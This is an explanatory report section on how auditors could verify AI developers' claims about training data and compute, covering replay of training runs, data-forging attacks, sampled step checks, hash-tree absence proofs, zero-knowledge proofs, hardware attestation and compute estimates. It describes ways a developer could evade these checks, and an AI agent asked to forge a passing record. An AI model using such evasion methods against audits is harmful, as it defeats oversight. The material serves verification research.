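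Liability gives financial auditors another reason to be careful. Under US securities law, investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue the accountants who certified false figures. The accountants can escape liability by proving they investigated reasonably. Voluntary AI reviewers owe the public no comparable duty. METR warned readers of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation not to rely on it as "robust formal oversight", partly because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information.

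Making AI auditors liable would give them a strong reason to refuse audits that are too narrow and to reject developers' assurances that they haven't tested. It could also drive out small nonprofits, which could not survive one large damages claim, and leave the work to big consultancies that sell other services to the same developers. US law bars accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit, and an AI audit law that imposed liability would probably need a similar ban.

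## Replay parts of the training run

A developer may delete a pirated book from its list of training data before giving its records to an assessor or a court. A verifier can test the records by repeating some of the training they describe and checking whether this produces the same weights. If it does, the verifier has more reason to trust the result when a search of the recorded data doesn't find the book.

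### Why the weights alone cannot settle the question

In each training step, the algorithm takes a group of texts, called a batch, calculates how each text would change the weights, and applies the average change. Different batches can produce nearly the same average change, just as 2 and 4 have the same average as 1 and 5.

In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) studied "unlearning", the removal of a person's data from a model. They found substitute training batches that left out the data in question but moved the weights almost identically, so the same weights could come from training with the data or without it. They conclude that neither the final weights nor the full series of checkpoints can formally prove that a developer did not use certain data. The only auditable claim a developer can make is that it ran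 a particular procedure and kept evidence that outsiders can check.

The same reasoning suggests that a developer could forge a training record by keeping the real checkpoints but listing different batches. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a verifier would notice this in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. They trained four small models, the largest with 5.7 million parameters, and repeated the training steps to measure how much honest repetitions differ. They then ran the known forging methods and measured how far the weights produced by each forged batch were from the recorded weights.

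When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the forged record's error was at least 10,000 times the largest difference seen in honest replays for two common number formats, and about 100 times for bfloat16, a less precise format. A verifier who had measured the differences between honest replays would easily reject such a record.

Forgeries came closest to passing when the forger replaced one example in a batch of 100 and the model used bfloat16. The forged result then sometimes missed its target by no more than an honest replay would, although the size of the miss varied a great deal over the run. This case matters most for narrow negative claims, because a developer would need to change only a few entries to hide one document.

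Suliman and colleagues also proved that, in simple, fully connected networks, two different single examples never produce exactly the same update, but different larger batches can. Nobody has an efficient way to find a forged batch that matches perfectly and contains only valid data, such as images whose pixel values are in the allowed range. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding one may be computationally infeasible.

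### How a verifier replays a run

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced replay as a way for a developer to prove that it had done the work of training a model. A year earlier, Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, had proposed a similar scheme at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, to guard against tampering with training data. Applied to a negative claim, the procedure is:

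1. Before training, the developer commits to the code, the settings, the data in order, and the random seed, a number that determines every random choice the program makes.
2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and records which data it used between them.
3. After training, the developer seals the record with a final commitment. Only then does the verifier draw segments at random, for the same reason as when sampling records.
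4. For each drawn segment, the developer hands over the checkpoints at both ends and the data in between, and the verifier checks them against the commitments.
5. The verifier retrains the segment from its first checkpoint and compares the result with the recorded second one.
6. The verifier searches the whole committed dataset for the forbidden material.

Berghoff's scheme stores the fingerprints in a hash tree, where one short fingerprint commits the developer to a large number of files. The developer can then reveal a few segments and keep the rest secret. Those segments are enough to check the training, but the search in the last step needs access to all the data, or at least to fingerprints detailed enough to search.

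A checkpoint used for replay must contain more than the weights. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists what else affects the next training step: the running averages that the training algorithm keeps of past adjustments, the state of the random number generator, and the current positions in the schedule of settings and in the data. A developer that saved only the weights cannot offer this kind of audit later.

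Checking the record's statistics, such as the loss at each step, takes less compute than replay, but it can miss fabricated runs. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested such checks in *SciCheck* on networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. The checks caught some kinds of tampering, but no detector they tested rated fabricated runs that reused genuine statistics as more suspicious than honest ones. Only retraining segments exposed these fabricated runs.

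### Why honest replays differ

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. If the computer does the subtraction first, the answer is 1. A training step contains a huge number of additions, and their order can change with the chip and the software. It can even change between two runs on the same machine, because some software times several versions of a calculation and picks the fastest. A replay can therefore differ slightly from the original run even when both sides are honest, and *OVIG* (2026), a replay scheme, allows for this.

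The verifier therefore measures how far apart the two results are. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, divide the gap by the distance the weights moved during the segment:

error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / [½ × (‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)]

Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the recorded weights at the start and end of the segment, and Ŵᵢ is the set of weights the verifier gets by replaying it. The double bars mean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences across all weights. If the recorded and replayed weights both end 10 units from the start and 0.1 units from each other, the error is 0.1/10, or 1%. The segment passes if the error is below a tolerance.

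According to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), a verifier should set the tolerance above the hardware noise and far below the distance between separate training runs. That upper limit is too high for a negative claim, because training on one hidden document changes the weights far less than a separate training run would. The tolerance must be smaller than the effect of the smallest violation the verifier wants to catch. Several published attacks on proof-of-learning succeeded because the tolerance was too loose.

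A verifier who tolerates only very small differences in the weights can reject honest developers. When Suliman and colleagues repeated the training of a small image model on the same type of graphics processor (GPU), the weights differed by about 10⁻⁸. On a different type of GPU, the difference was about 10⁻⁷, and it reached 10⁻⁶ when the software used a fixed order of operations on each GPU. A verifier who set the tolerance at 10⁻⁸ after testing only their own GPU would wrongly accuse a developer that had used the other type.

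The difference was exactly zero when the order of operations was fixed and the hardware and software were the same. Xia and colleagues have since reproduced 2,100 training steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. With exact replay, the verifier can set the tolerance to zero, which rules out the small forgeries described above. A developer that expects to be audited should therefore choose deterministic software before training, and the verifier should reserve matching chips. Xia and colleagues only fine-tuned with LoRA, so their result does not show that exact replay is practical for pretraining on tens of thousands of chips.

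### A cheaper test based on memorisation

Choi and colleagues defined the broader goal of proof-of-training-data, a protocol that lets a developer show a verifier which data produced a set of weights. It should defeat even a cheat who uses more computing than the original training took, whereas proof-of-learning only has to defeat one who uses less. Choi and colleagues describe their methods as heuristics that do not yet provably meet this standard.

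Their main contribution is a test that can cover every segment without retraining. It relies on the same effect as membership inference, a lower loss on texts the model has trained on. Choi and colleagues measure memorisation of a text d by a model with weights W as:

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on d

They then calculate how much it changed over a segment:

ΔM = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

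Suppose the average held-out loss before a segment is 3.25 and the loss on a text is 3.24, so M is 0.01. After the segment, the figures are 3.20 and 3.05, so M is 0.15. The rise of 0.14 suggests that the text was in that segment, consistent with the record.

Choi and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which they trained for 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000. On average, memorisation of each segment's data was highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment, then faded. Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters followed the same pattern, which was clearer in the larger models. The pattern did not hold when they simulated a record that joined two separate runs, or when they invented checkpoints between two real ones. A related test could detect that a developer had skipped as little as 5% of the data it claimed to have used.

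The test takes little compute because it uses only 1% of the texts. Each segment requires four sets of losses: on the segment's own texts before and after training, on held-out texts, and on texts from elsewhere in the run. Measuring the loss on a text takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so the total is 4 × 0.01 × 1/3, or about 1.3% of the original training compute. Retraining any suspicious segments takes additional compute.

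Choi and colleagues also make it harder to rewrite the dataset afterwards. The developer calculates the random seed from the data:

seed = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a cryptographic fingerprint, d₁ to dₐ are the items in the dataset, ∘ means joining end to end, and r is a number the developer chooses to allow several experiments. The seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later removes one book from the list, the seed changes completely, and the checkpoints no longer match the order the new seed produces. Deriving the starting weights from the seed also prevents the developer from secretly starting with a model it has already trained.

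### Added data is the hard case

A developer that falsely claims not to have done something has usually trained on data it did not declare. The memorisation test is weak at detecting this because it checks whether the model trained on the declared texts, which it may have done while also training on others. When Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to one segment of the GPT-2 run, the memorisation results did not change.

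Retraining the segment revealed the extra data, and the weights had also moved unusually far. But the smallest addition tested on GPT-2 was 5% of a segment, or about 25 million tokens, which is roughly 250 novels of 100,000 tokens each. The paper acknowledges that its method does not address small additions and so cannot yet detect copyright violations.

If the claim concerns a particular book, the verifier has the text and could check each checkpoint for a sudden jump in memorisation of it. This should work better than testing only the finished model, because traces fade during later training, as they did in the OLMo experiment. Choi and colleagues do not report trying this with hidden books, so it is unknown how often the test would detect one.

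The verifier also needs enough suitable chips to retrain a segment. If the segment is too large, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could retrain it on its own machines and save checkpoints closer together. The verifier would then pick a smaller piece, and the two would repeat the process until the piece was small enough for the verifier to retrain independently. Choi and colleagues also suggest running the checks on an isolated computing cluster that both sides trust, since the verifier would otherwise receive the developer's data, weights and code.

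### Training Witnesses

Checkpoints take up too much storage for a developer to keep one for every step. If a model has 100 billion weights and a full checkpoint needs 12 bytes per weight, one checkpoint takes up 1.2 terabytes and 100,000 take up 120 petabytes. Liu and Sharma (2026) avoid this in *Training Witnesses* by storing a small fingerprint of each step and replaying a random 1% of steps during the run, while the necessary data is still available.

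A recording program runs beside the training program. For each step, it records fingerprints of the batch, and of the weights and the training algorithm's other stored values before and after the step. It then uses the finished entry to choose at random whether to check the step. If the step is chosen, the program immediately reruns it on the developer's chips and compares the results. The developer cannot know which steps will be checked until it has committed to their contents.

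Each entry also contains a fingerprint of the previous entry and a signature made with a key that the program uses only once. Altering or removing an entry would break the chain of fingerprints. The weights at the end of one step must match those at the start of the next, so a developer cannot do extra training between entries without the verifier noticing. Any hidden training would have to happen inside a recorded step, where a replay can expose it.

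Because fingerprinting every weight at every step would be slow, the program multiplies each matrix of weights θ by a smaller fixed random matrix Q and fingerprints the product, θQ, which Liu and Sharma call a sketch. They prove that if Q has l columns, changing l or fewer weights in a row of θ always changes the sketch.

The program also records a hash, or short numerical fingerprint, of every run of L consecutive tokens in each batch. To check whether the developer trained on a passage (a membership query) or left it out (an exclusion query), the verifier calculates the passage's hashes in the same way and looks for matches. Liu and Sharma claim protection against a developer who falsely says it left a passage out, but only when the verifier has the training data as well as the model. Hash matching, like a word-overlap search, misses paraphrases and translations.

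Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On the largest model, the system made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. It detected hidden training sequences with near certainty at the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model's behaviour. The tests spread these sequences evenly over the run, and the chance of detection depends on how many steps contain them.

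### What replaying 1% of steps can detect

If the program replays each step with probability p, and k steps contain hidden data, the chance of detecting at least one is:

Pr(detection) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, replay misses a single hidden step 99% of the time. The chance of detection reaches 99% only if the developer hides at least 459 steps, since 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01. The table also shows how much a clean result lowers a 20% suspicion that the developer hid steps, assuming that honest runs always pass.

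| Steps with hidden data | Chance of detection | Suspicion after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 19.8% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 18.4% |
| 100 | 63% | 8.4% |
| 299 | 95% | 1.2% |
| 459 | 99% | 0.2% |

A whole benchmark could fit in one training step. GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test, has 198 questions. Each step in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run processed 491,520 tokens, or almost 2,500 per question. If a developer trained on the benchmark in a single step, replaying 1% of the steps would almost certainly miss it. If the developer trained on it ten times, each in a separate step, the replay would still miss all ten about 90% of the time.

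Replaying 1% of steps is good evidence against large amounts of undeclared training data, but almost no evidence against a small test set or a single book. To have a 95% chance of detecting data hidden in 100 steps, the program would have to replay about 3% of steps. That rises to about 26% for data hidden in ten steps and 95% for data hidden in one.

Making a fixed number of checks has the same limit. Xia and colleagues calculate that checking 10 steps of a 200-step run has a 5% chance of catching a single bad step and a 41% chance of catching at least one of ten. In Berghoff's example, a developer that falsifies five of 2,500 segments escapes detection about 90% of the time when a verifier checks 50.

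The formula also assumes that the verifier decides separately for each step whether to replay it. If the verifier instead replays 1% of long segments, and all 459 hidden steps are in the same segment, the chance of detection drops from 99% to 1%, because the steps are either all replayed or all missed. Short segments are therefore better, though they need more checkpoints. The number of false entries also doesn't limit the amount of hidden training because, as Berghoff points out, nobody can confirm how many steps a recorded segment contains without replaying it.

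Verifiers can try to improve on random selection by concentrating on suspicious steps. Xia and colleagues ranked steps by how much the loss changed and how far the weights moved. In 200-step runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, the group ranked most unusual contained 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, but only 1 of 15 skipped steps. Targeting that group cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two trials with altered learning rates, but increased it by 38% in a trial with skipped steps. A verifier should therefore still choose a large share of steps at random, especially since these savings do not extend to hidden text.

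### What the guarantee assumes

In Training Witnesses, the developer's own machines do the replaying, which makes verification cheap. The verifier must then rely on several assumptions:

| Assumption | What the verifier loses if it is false |
|---|---|
| The developer cannot alter or imitate the part of the recording program that signs entries | The signed record itself, including the reported replays |
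| The verifier has the exact starting weights and knows where they came from | Evidence about any training before the record began |
| The developer gets one registered attempt per run, and an abandoned attempt counts as a failure | The stated chance of detection, because the developer could discard attempts that failed |
| The training program is self-contained and too small to hold much data | Assurance that all the information came from the recorded batches |
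| A replay always exposes a false step that it covers | The simple formula above, which would overstate the chance of detection |

The method depends most on the first assumption. Liu and Sharma protect the signing program by disguising its code, and describe some of their other protections as "best-effort". They gave an AI agent, Kimi K3, a copy of the software and asked it to produce a false record that would pass. It failed after eight hours. This is mildly reassuring, but it was one attempt by one agent, and Liu and Sharma acknowledge that they did not conduct a full professional security audit. They also describe a stronger version that would use a zero-knowledge proof system instead of disguised code.

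The starting weights matter most for fine-tuning. A valid record could show that a developer did not use a book during fine-tuning, even though the base model was already trained on it. The verifier would also need a record of the base model's training, and would need to search for undeclared earlier training.

Liu and Sharma argue that a developer who cheated and kept retrying would need about 100 full training runs to get one that passed. By the formula above, that figure is right for about 459 hidden steps. With one hidden step, 99% of first attempts would pass, so the limit on attempts gives little protection against small violations. The rule also needs a safe way to resume training after a hardware fault, or honest developers would often fail it.

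Liu and Sharma have partly proved the last assumption. They show that, apart from a negligible chance of a cryptographic failure, a replay detects any false step that changes both the weights and the training algorithm's stored averages. Hidden text would normally change both. Their proof gives a much weaker guarantee for steps that change only the weights. For those, the evidence comes mainly from experiments with a 100-million-parameter model, in which Liu and Sharma could not evade the sketch without seriously damaging the model.

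Replay is less useful for promises about reinforcement learning. Choi and colleagues exclude it because the model generates its training data during the run, so the developer cannot commit to the data in advance. Liu and Sharma's system can record any self-contained update, which could include reinforcement learning. But a replay of the update would take the grader's scores as given, so it could confirm that those scores led to the recorded weights but not whether the grader had read the chain of thought. To check that, the verifier would also have to rerun the reward code with the chain of thought altered, as Redwood Research proposes.

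## Prove properties of the run with cryptography and secure hardware

A verifier needs a developer's training data to search it or replay part of the training run, but many developers want to keep that data secret most of all. A developer can use cryptography to prove a statement about its data without handing the data over. In secure hardware, a chip signs a report of which program the machine ran.

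### Prove that an item is absent

The developer computes a fingerprint of every item in its training data, sorts the fingerprints and combines them in pairs into a hash tree. It publishes the fingerprint at the top, called the root. To prove that a text is absent from the data, it shows two neighbouring entries, one lower and one higher than the text's fingerprint.

Suppose the data has four items, with the fingerprints 112, 387, 604 and 871 (real ones are far longer). If H is the function that makes fingerprints, then:

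root = H( H(112, 387), H(604, 871) )

The forbidden book has the fingerprint 450. The developer shows the verifier that 387 is the second entry and 604 the third, and supplies the other values needed to recompute the root. Because the list is sorted and these two entries are neighbours, 450 is not on it. In such a small tree, the proof exposes all four fingerprints. For a list of a billion items, the proof needs at most 58 fingerprints besides the two neighbours, or less than 2 kilobytes in total.

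The internet's domain name system already uses proofs of this kind, called authenticated denial of existence (Gieben and Mekking, 2014, *Authenticated Denial in DNS*). In an example from CircleID (2021), a server answered a query for example.name by stating that no domain name had a hash between 5SU9… and 5T48…. The hash of example.name begins 5SVV, so the name did not exist. An older version of the system gave the neighbouring names instead of their hashes, which revealed names that nobody had asked about. Hashes hide the neighbouring names better, but anyone who guesses a name can compute its hash and compare. In the same way, a rival with a copy of a neighbouring document could confirm that it was in a developer's training data.

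A developer can cheat by building the tree out of order. It could leave 387 and 604 side by side and put 450 somewhere else, and the proof that 450 is absent would still pass. *Why you should probably never sort your Merkle tree's leaves* (2023) describes this attack and two remedies. The developer can record in each branch the lowest and highest fingerprints below it, or use a tree in which an item's fingerprint determines its position. Laurie and Kasper's *Revocation Transparency* proposes a tree of the second kind with a slot for every possible fingerprint, where an empty slot proves absence. The tree has 2²⁵⁶ slots, but a computer can handle it because empty branches of the same size all have the same hash. With either remedy, a developer can prove that an item is present or that it is absent, but not both.

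Even a sound proof covers only one exact text. SHA-256, a standard fingerprint function, turns "hello" into a number that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. If the developer removed one comma from the book, the fingerprint might change from 450 to 733. The developer could then train on the whole book and still truthfully prove that 450 was absent. This could also happen by accident, because two digital editions of a book rarely match exactly.

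Fingerprinting every 13-word sequence, as in a word-overlap search, would catch a copy with a changed comma but not a paraphrase. The promise would also need to allow some matches, such as fewer than 100, because a 100,000-word book has 99,988 of these sequences and some will appear in reviews that quote it.

### Link the list to the weights

A proof of absence shows only that a record is not on the developer's list of training data, and the developer may have trained on data it did not list. The developer therefore also needs to prove that running a stated training program on the listed data produced the model's weights. A zero-knowledge proof can establish this without revealing the data or the weights. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) combines the two kinds of proof to give people evidence that a developer has removed their record and updated its model.

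To make a zero-knowledge proof, the developer writes the calculation as a set of equations between whole numbers, commits to every intermediate value, and answers random challenges about those values. The challenges are designed so that a false value would almost certainly be caught.

Matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the work in training, shows why checking can be cheaper than computing. Suppose the developer says that A × B = C, where each matrix has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Recomputing C in the ordinary way takes 10¹² multiplications. The verifier can instead choose a random column of numbers, r, and check whether:

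A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes only 3 × 10⁸ multiplications, and if C is wrong, the two sides almost always differ. A zero-knowledge proof applies similar checks to values that the verifier never sees.

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the training procedure, often a trade secret, is normally public in these proofs because the verifier's software contains it.

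### What the proofs cost

Verifiers can check a proof in seconds or less, but developers need far longer to produce one. The measurements and estimates below come from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026), and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). Some of these figures describe other teams' systems.

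| What the developer proves | Model | Time to produce the proof | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training step | VGG-11, a small image model | About 15 minutes | Liang and colleagues |
| A full run of 150 passes, step by step | VGG-11 | 118,671 hours (estimate) | Tan and colleagues |
| One fine-tuning step with LoRA | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds | Xia and colleagues |
| The main operations in processing a 512-token text, without training | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds | Liang and colleagues |

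The estimate for VGG-11 is more than 13 years. Proving a LoRA step takes roughly 1,000 times as long as running it. At 249 seconds per proof, proving 10,000 steps would take 29 days on one GPU.

Proofs take so much computation partly because they must cover a large number of intermediate values. Proving a single LoRA step for a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, which fits on one GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time. Another reason is that proof systems work with whole numbers, while GPUs round fractions. *Bits under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026) found that imitating GPU arithmetic could make proving more than 1,200 times slower. Most systems therefore prove a whole-number version of the model, so a proof of training covers a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the released weights.

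In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer commits to its finished weights, the auditor chooses some texts, and the developer proves the model's loss on them, without having to prove anything about the training. An outsider could use this to run a membership test on a closed model. The proof would ensure that the loss is correct, but it would not make the test any better at detecting training texts. The developer also sees the auditor's texts, so the method would not keep benchmark questions secret.

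### A blueprint for frontier training

Baker and colleagues estimated that proving a full pretraining run with existing methods would multiply its computing cost by about 500,000. At that rate, proving a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, published in June 2026, argue that a different design could make it affordable:

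1. Before training, the developer publishes a commitment to its dataset, its starting weights, a private description of the procedure and the promises it wants to prove.
2. It trains with software that gives exactly the same result each time. At every step, it commits to some of the intermediate values in each layer.
3. A device that the auditor installs on the network records fingerprints of the traffic between machines, which makes it hard for the developer to invent a run that never happened.
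4. The auditor picks steps, and values within them, at random. The developer reruns those steps and proves that the chosen values are correct and match its earlier commitments.

Most of the saving comes from proving only a sample. The quick matrix check fails on GPU arithmetic because the two sides round differently, so the auditor tests individual entries of C. If 1% of the entries are wrong, a sample of 4,605 has about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing them all. If only one entry in 10,000 is wrong, that chance rises to 63%. A hidden document would probably alter most entries in the weight update for its step, so the auditor would likely catch it if they sampled that step. They would learn little about the steps they didn't sample, which is also the weakness of replaying 1% of a run.

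The developer could commit in advance to several negative claims, such as that the run had no reinforcement learning phase or stayed below a compute limit. It could also promise that a public classifier would flag less than a stated share of its data. A classifier might recognise paraphrases that a fingerprint would miss. But the developer would prove this promise from a sample of the data, so the proof could show that the share of forbidden text was small without showing that any particular book was absent.

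Nobody has built the system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that it would add about 2–10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and that a working prototype is about 36 months away. They list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof, in GPU arithmetic, of the calculations that update a full language model's weights, which nobody has done even for a model with a million parameters. Chips also make silent errors, perhaps 100 to 1,000 in a run of this size, and an auditor can't yet distinguish them from tampering.

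The design covers only single-site pretraining of models that use all their weights on every token. It therefore excludes the many leading models that activate only some of their weights at a time, and the reinforcement learning that most leading models go through. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes evaluating the evidence on isolated computers, with zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B" if they mature.

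### When a valid certificate misleads

A developer can also mislead an auditor with a proof that contains no false statement. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) examined nine schemes for certifying properties such as accuracy and fairness, and found six at least partly vulnerable. In their main attack, the developer knows the audit questions before it commits to its model. It trains the model on those questions with the right answers and on slightly altered versions with wrong ones. In one test, the model scored over 99% on the audit questions but under 30% on new ones. The developer could still honestly prove both the training and the audit score. Most of the experiments used decision trees, a simple kind of model, but early trials suggest the attack also works on neural networks.

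Luck and colleagues' remedy is for the developer to commit to the model before the auditor draws the questions. The developer then proves the result. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5%, draws 10,000 questions and passes any model that gets no more than 7% of them wrong. A model whose true error rate is above 9% would pass less than once in 1,000 audits.

The same remedy does not work for proofs of training, because the developer chooses the training data. Tan and colleagues state that such proofs generally assume the committed dataset is authentic. A developer could have another model paraphrase a forbidden book, commit to a dataset containing the paraphrase, and then prove both that the dataset does not contain the book and that the model was trained on exactly that dataset. Luck and colleagues suggest that independent parties could sign each record at its source, but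 they leave an efficient and provably secure version to future work.

### Let a chip vouch for the program

Secure hardware is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof because it replaces the mathematics with a signature. When a server starts, it computes a fingerprint of each piece of software before running it, and a security chip folds that fingerprint into a running value:

new value = H(old value, fingerprint of the next program)

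Changing any of the programs, or the order in which they load, changes the final value. In a process called remote attestation, the chip signs this value together with a random number that the verifier sends with its request, which prevents the developer from reusing an old report. The verifier then checks the signature and compares the value with the one the approved software should produce.

Many processors can also run a program in a protected area of memory that the machine's owner cannot normally read or change. Nvidia has offered a similar mode on its data centre GPUs since the H100. A developer could load its training data into a protected area and let an attested program search the data for a book. The program could look for paraphrases as well as exact matches and report only the result. The verifier would have to trust the chip's maker, which a zero-knowledge proof does not require.

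A signed fingerprint is useful only if the verifier knows which program it belongs to. An operator can publish approved programs in a public log that lets it add entries but not remove them. Laurie and Kasper describe how an operator could cheat with a changeable list by altering an entry, showing the altered list to one victim and then changing it back. If every version of the list has to go into a permanent log, everyone can see both changes.

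### Apple's promise not to keep user data

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, uses attestation to support a negative claim in a consumer product. The service handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple promises that it uses the data only to answer the request, does not keep it afterwards and gives no one, including its own staff, access to it.

The servers run on Apple's chips, with software that has no remote login for administrators and limits what the logs can contain. Apple designed the servers to delete a user's data after answering, and each restart destroys the keys to anything left in storage. Before sending a request, the user's device encrypts it for specific servers and checks that their signed reports match software in a public log. Apple publishes the software so that researchers can inspect it, and offers rewards of up to $1 million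 for serious flaws. Requests also pass through another company's relay that hides the user's internet address, which makes it hard for Apple to send one person's requests to a compromised server.

This is much stronger than a privacy policy, because a server running unlisted software should receive no requests it can read. But the log shows only which software is running, so researchers still have to check whether that software could leak or keep data. Users also have to trust Apple, which makes the chips, runs the servers and writes the software that checks the reports. Apple says an outside observer monitors part of the hardware checking done before use.

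A similar system could help ARC Prize, which has to trust developers not to keep its test questions. The system would send encrypted questions only to servers running a model inside software that researchers had inspected. The developer could keep its weights private while ARC Prize kept its questions hidden from the developer's staff.

### A pilot of attested fine-tuning

In 2024 Aguirre and Millet presented AICert, a prototype from the Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security. It uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most servers, to record the software a machine loads. It then links the fine-tuning code and data to the resulting weights in a signed certificate. A verifier who has the data can check that its fingerprint matches the one in the certificate.

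The certificate does not show whether the data includes a particular book, so someone still has to search the data for it. The AICert prototype worked only for fine-tuning, so the base model could already have been trained on the book. It was also limited to public data and Microsoft's Azure cloud, and it used a virtual version of the security chip, so the verifier would have to trust Microsoft too. When Aguirre and Millet published the work, no third party had audited the system or tested how well it withstood attack.

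### Physical attacks

In 2025 several academic teams showed that a person with physical access to a server could defeat these protections using inexpensive equipment. Some teams extracted keys that would let an attacker sign false reports, and one showed that this could also undermine attestation for Nvidia's GPUs. Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to resist such physical attacks.

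That answer may satisfy a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider and trusts the provider's guards. It is much less reassuring to a verifier, because the developer may own the building and have months alone with the machines. The verifier could ask for tamper-evident seals, cameras and surprise inspections, or require the developer to train in a data centre that someone else controls. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to develop and deploy. They add that governments may not want to rely on the few companies that make such chips.

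### What attestation cannot show

If the hardware is sound, attestation shows that a particular program ran on particular inputs, but not that nothing else ran elsewhere. Suppose a developer completes an attested training run on clean data, then fine-tunes the model on a forbidden book using an ordinary server. The fine-tuned weights will have a different fingerprint from the attested ones, but the verifier will notice only if they can check which weights the public service is using.

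A developer could close that gap by attesting the public service as well. The developer could then support the claim "we did not train this model on this book", as long as the signed records go back to the random starting weights and an attested search of all the data does not find the book. The verifier would also have to ask where the data came from, because another model trained on the book might have written some of the data.

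The claim "we have never trained any model on this book" is much harder to support, because it covers every machine the company has used. Suppose a verifier sees a 20% chance that this claim is false, with 12 percentage points for a violation in the attested run and 8 for one on machines that sent no report. Even if attestation completely rules out a violation in the attested run, the chance falls only to about 9%, or 8 / (8 + 80).

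## Account for the compute of a training run

A promise to stay below a compute limit is easier to check than a promise not to train on a particular book, because job logs, cloud invoices and electricity bills all record part of a large training run. The verifier has to calculate the number of operations from those records, work out which operations count under the law, and make sure the same chips did no other training.

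### Two estimates of the same run

One estimate starts from the model:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. For each token, the model multiplies by every weight and adds up the results, which takes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more per weight. If a model uses only some of its weights on each token, only those active weights count.

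The other estimate starts from the hardware:

operations = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. It is always well below 100% because chips wait for data and for one another.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model, released in December 2024, to compare the two. The example is old, but most leading developers publish neither set of figures. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the first formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Pretraining took about 2.66 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, each of which can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At full speed, the chips would have done 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations. They therefore ran at about 35% of full speed, which is plausible.

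The percentage depends on the number format. An H800 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for most of V3's calculations. The same run reached only 17% of that higher peak. If a developer reports "35% utilisation" without naming the format, a verifier who picks the wrong peak will be off by a factor of two.

A verifier who doesn't trust the reported utilisation can assume 100% and calculate the maximum compute. For V3's pretraining hours, the maximum is 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, just under the EU's limit of 10²⁵. In 8-bit arithmetic it is 1.9 × 10²⁵, so the verifier would also need evidence that utilisation stayed below about 53%.

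Comparing the estimates can expose a developer that understates only one of them. Had DeepSeek reported half the tokens, the implied utilisation would have fallen to 17% of the 16-bit peak, and a verifier would have asked why. But if the verifier accepts any utilisation from 30% to 45%, a developer that achieved 45% can leave out a third of its tokens without being noticed. A developer that also hides chip-hours can make the two estimates agree, so the verifier should get the hours from someone else, such as the cloud provider.

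The first formula is easy to misuse. Using V3's total of 671 billion parameters gives 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high and well over the EU limit. The formula also omits some compute that grows with the length of the text. In a model with standard attention and layers 8,000 units wide, this omitted compute equals all the rest at about 96,000 tokens, so the formula can badly understate the compute used for reinforcement learning on very long chains of thought.

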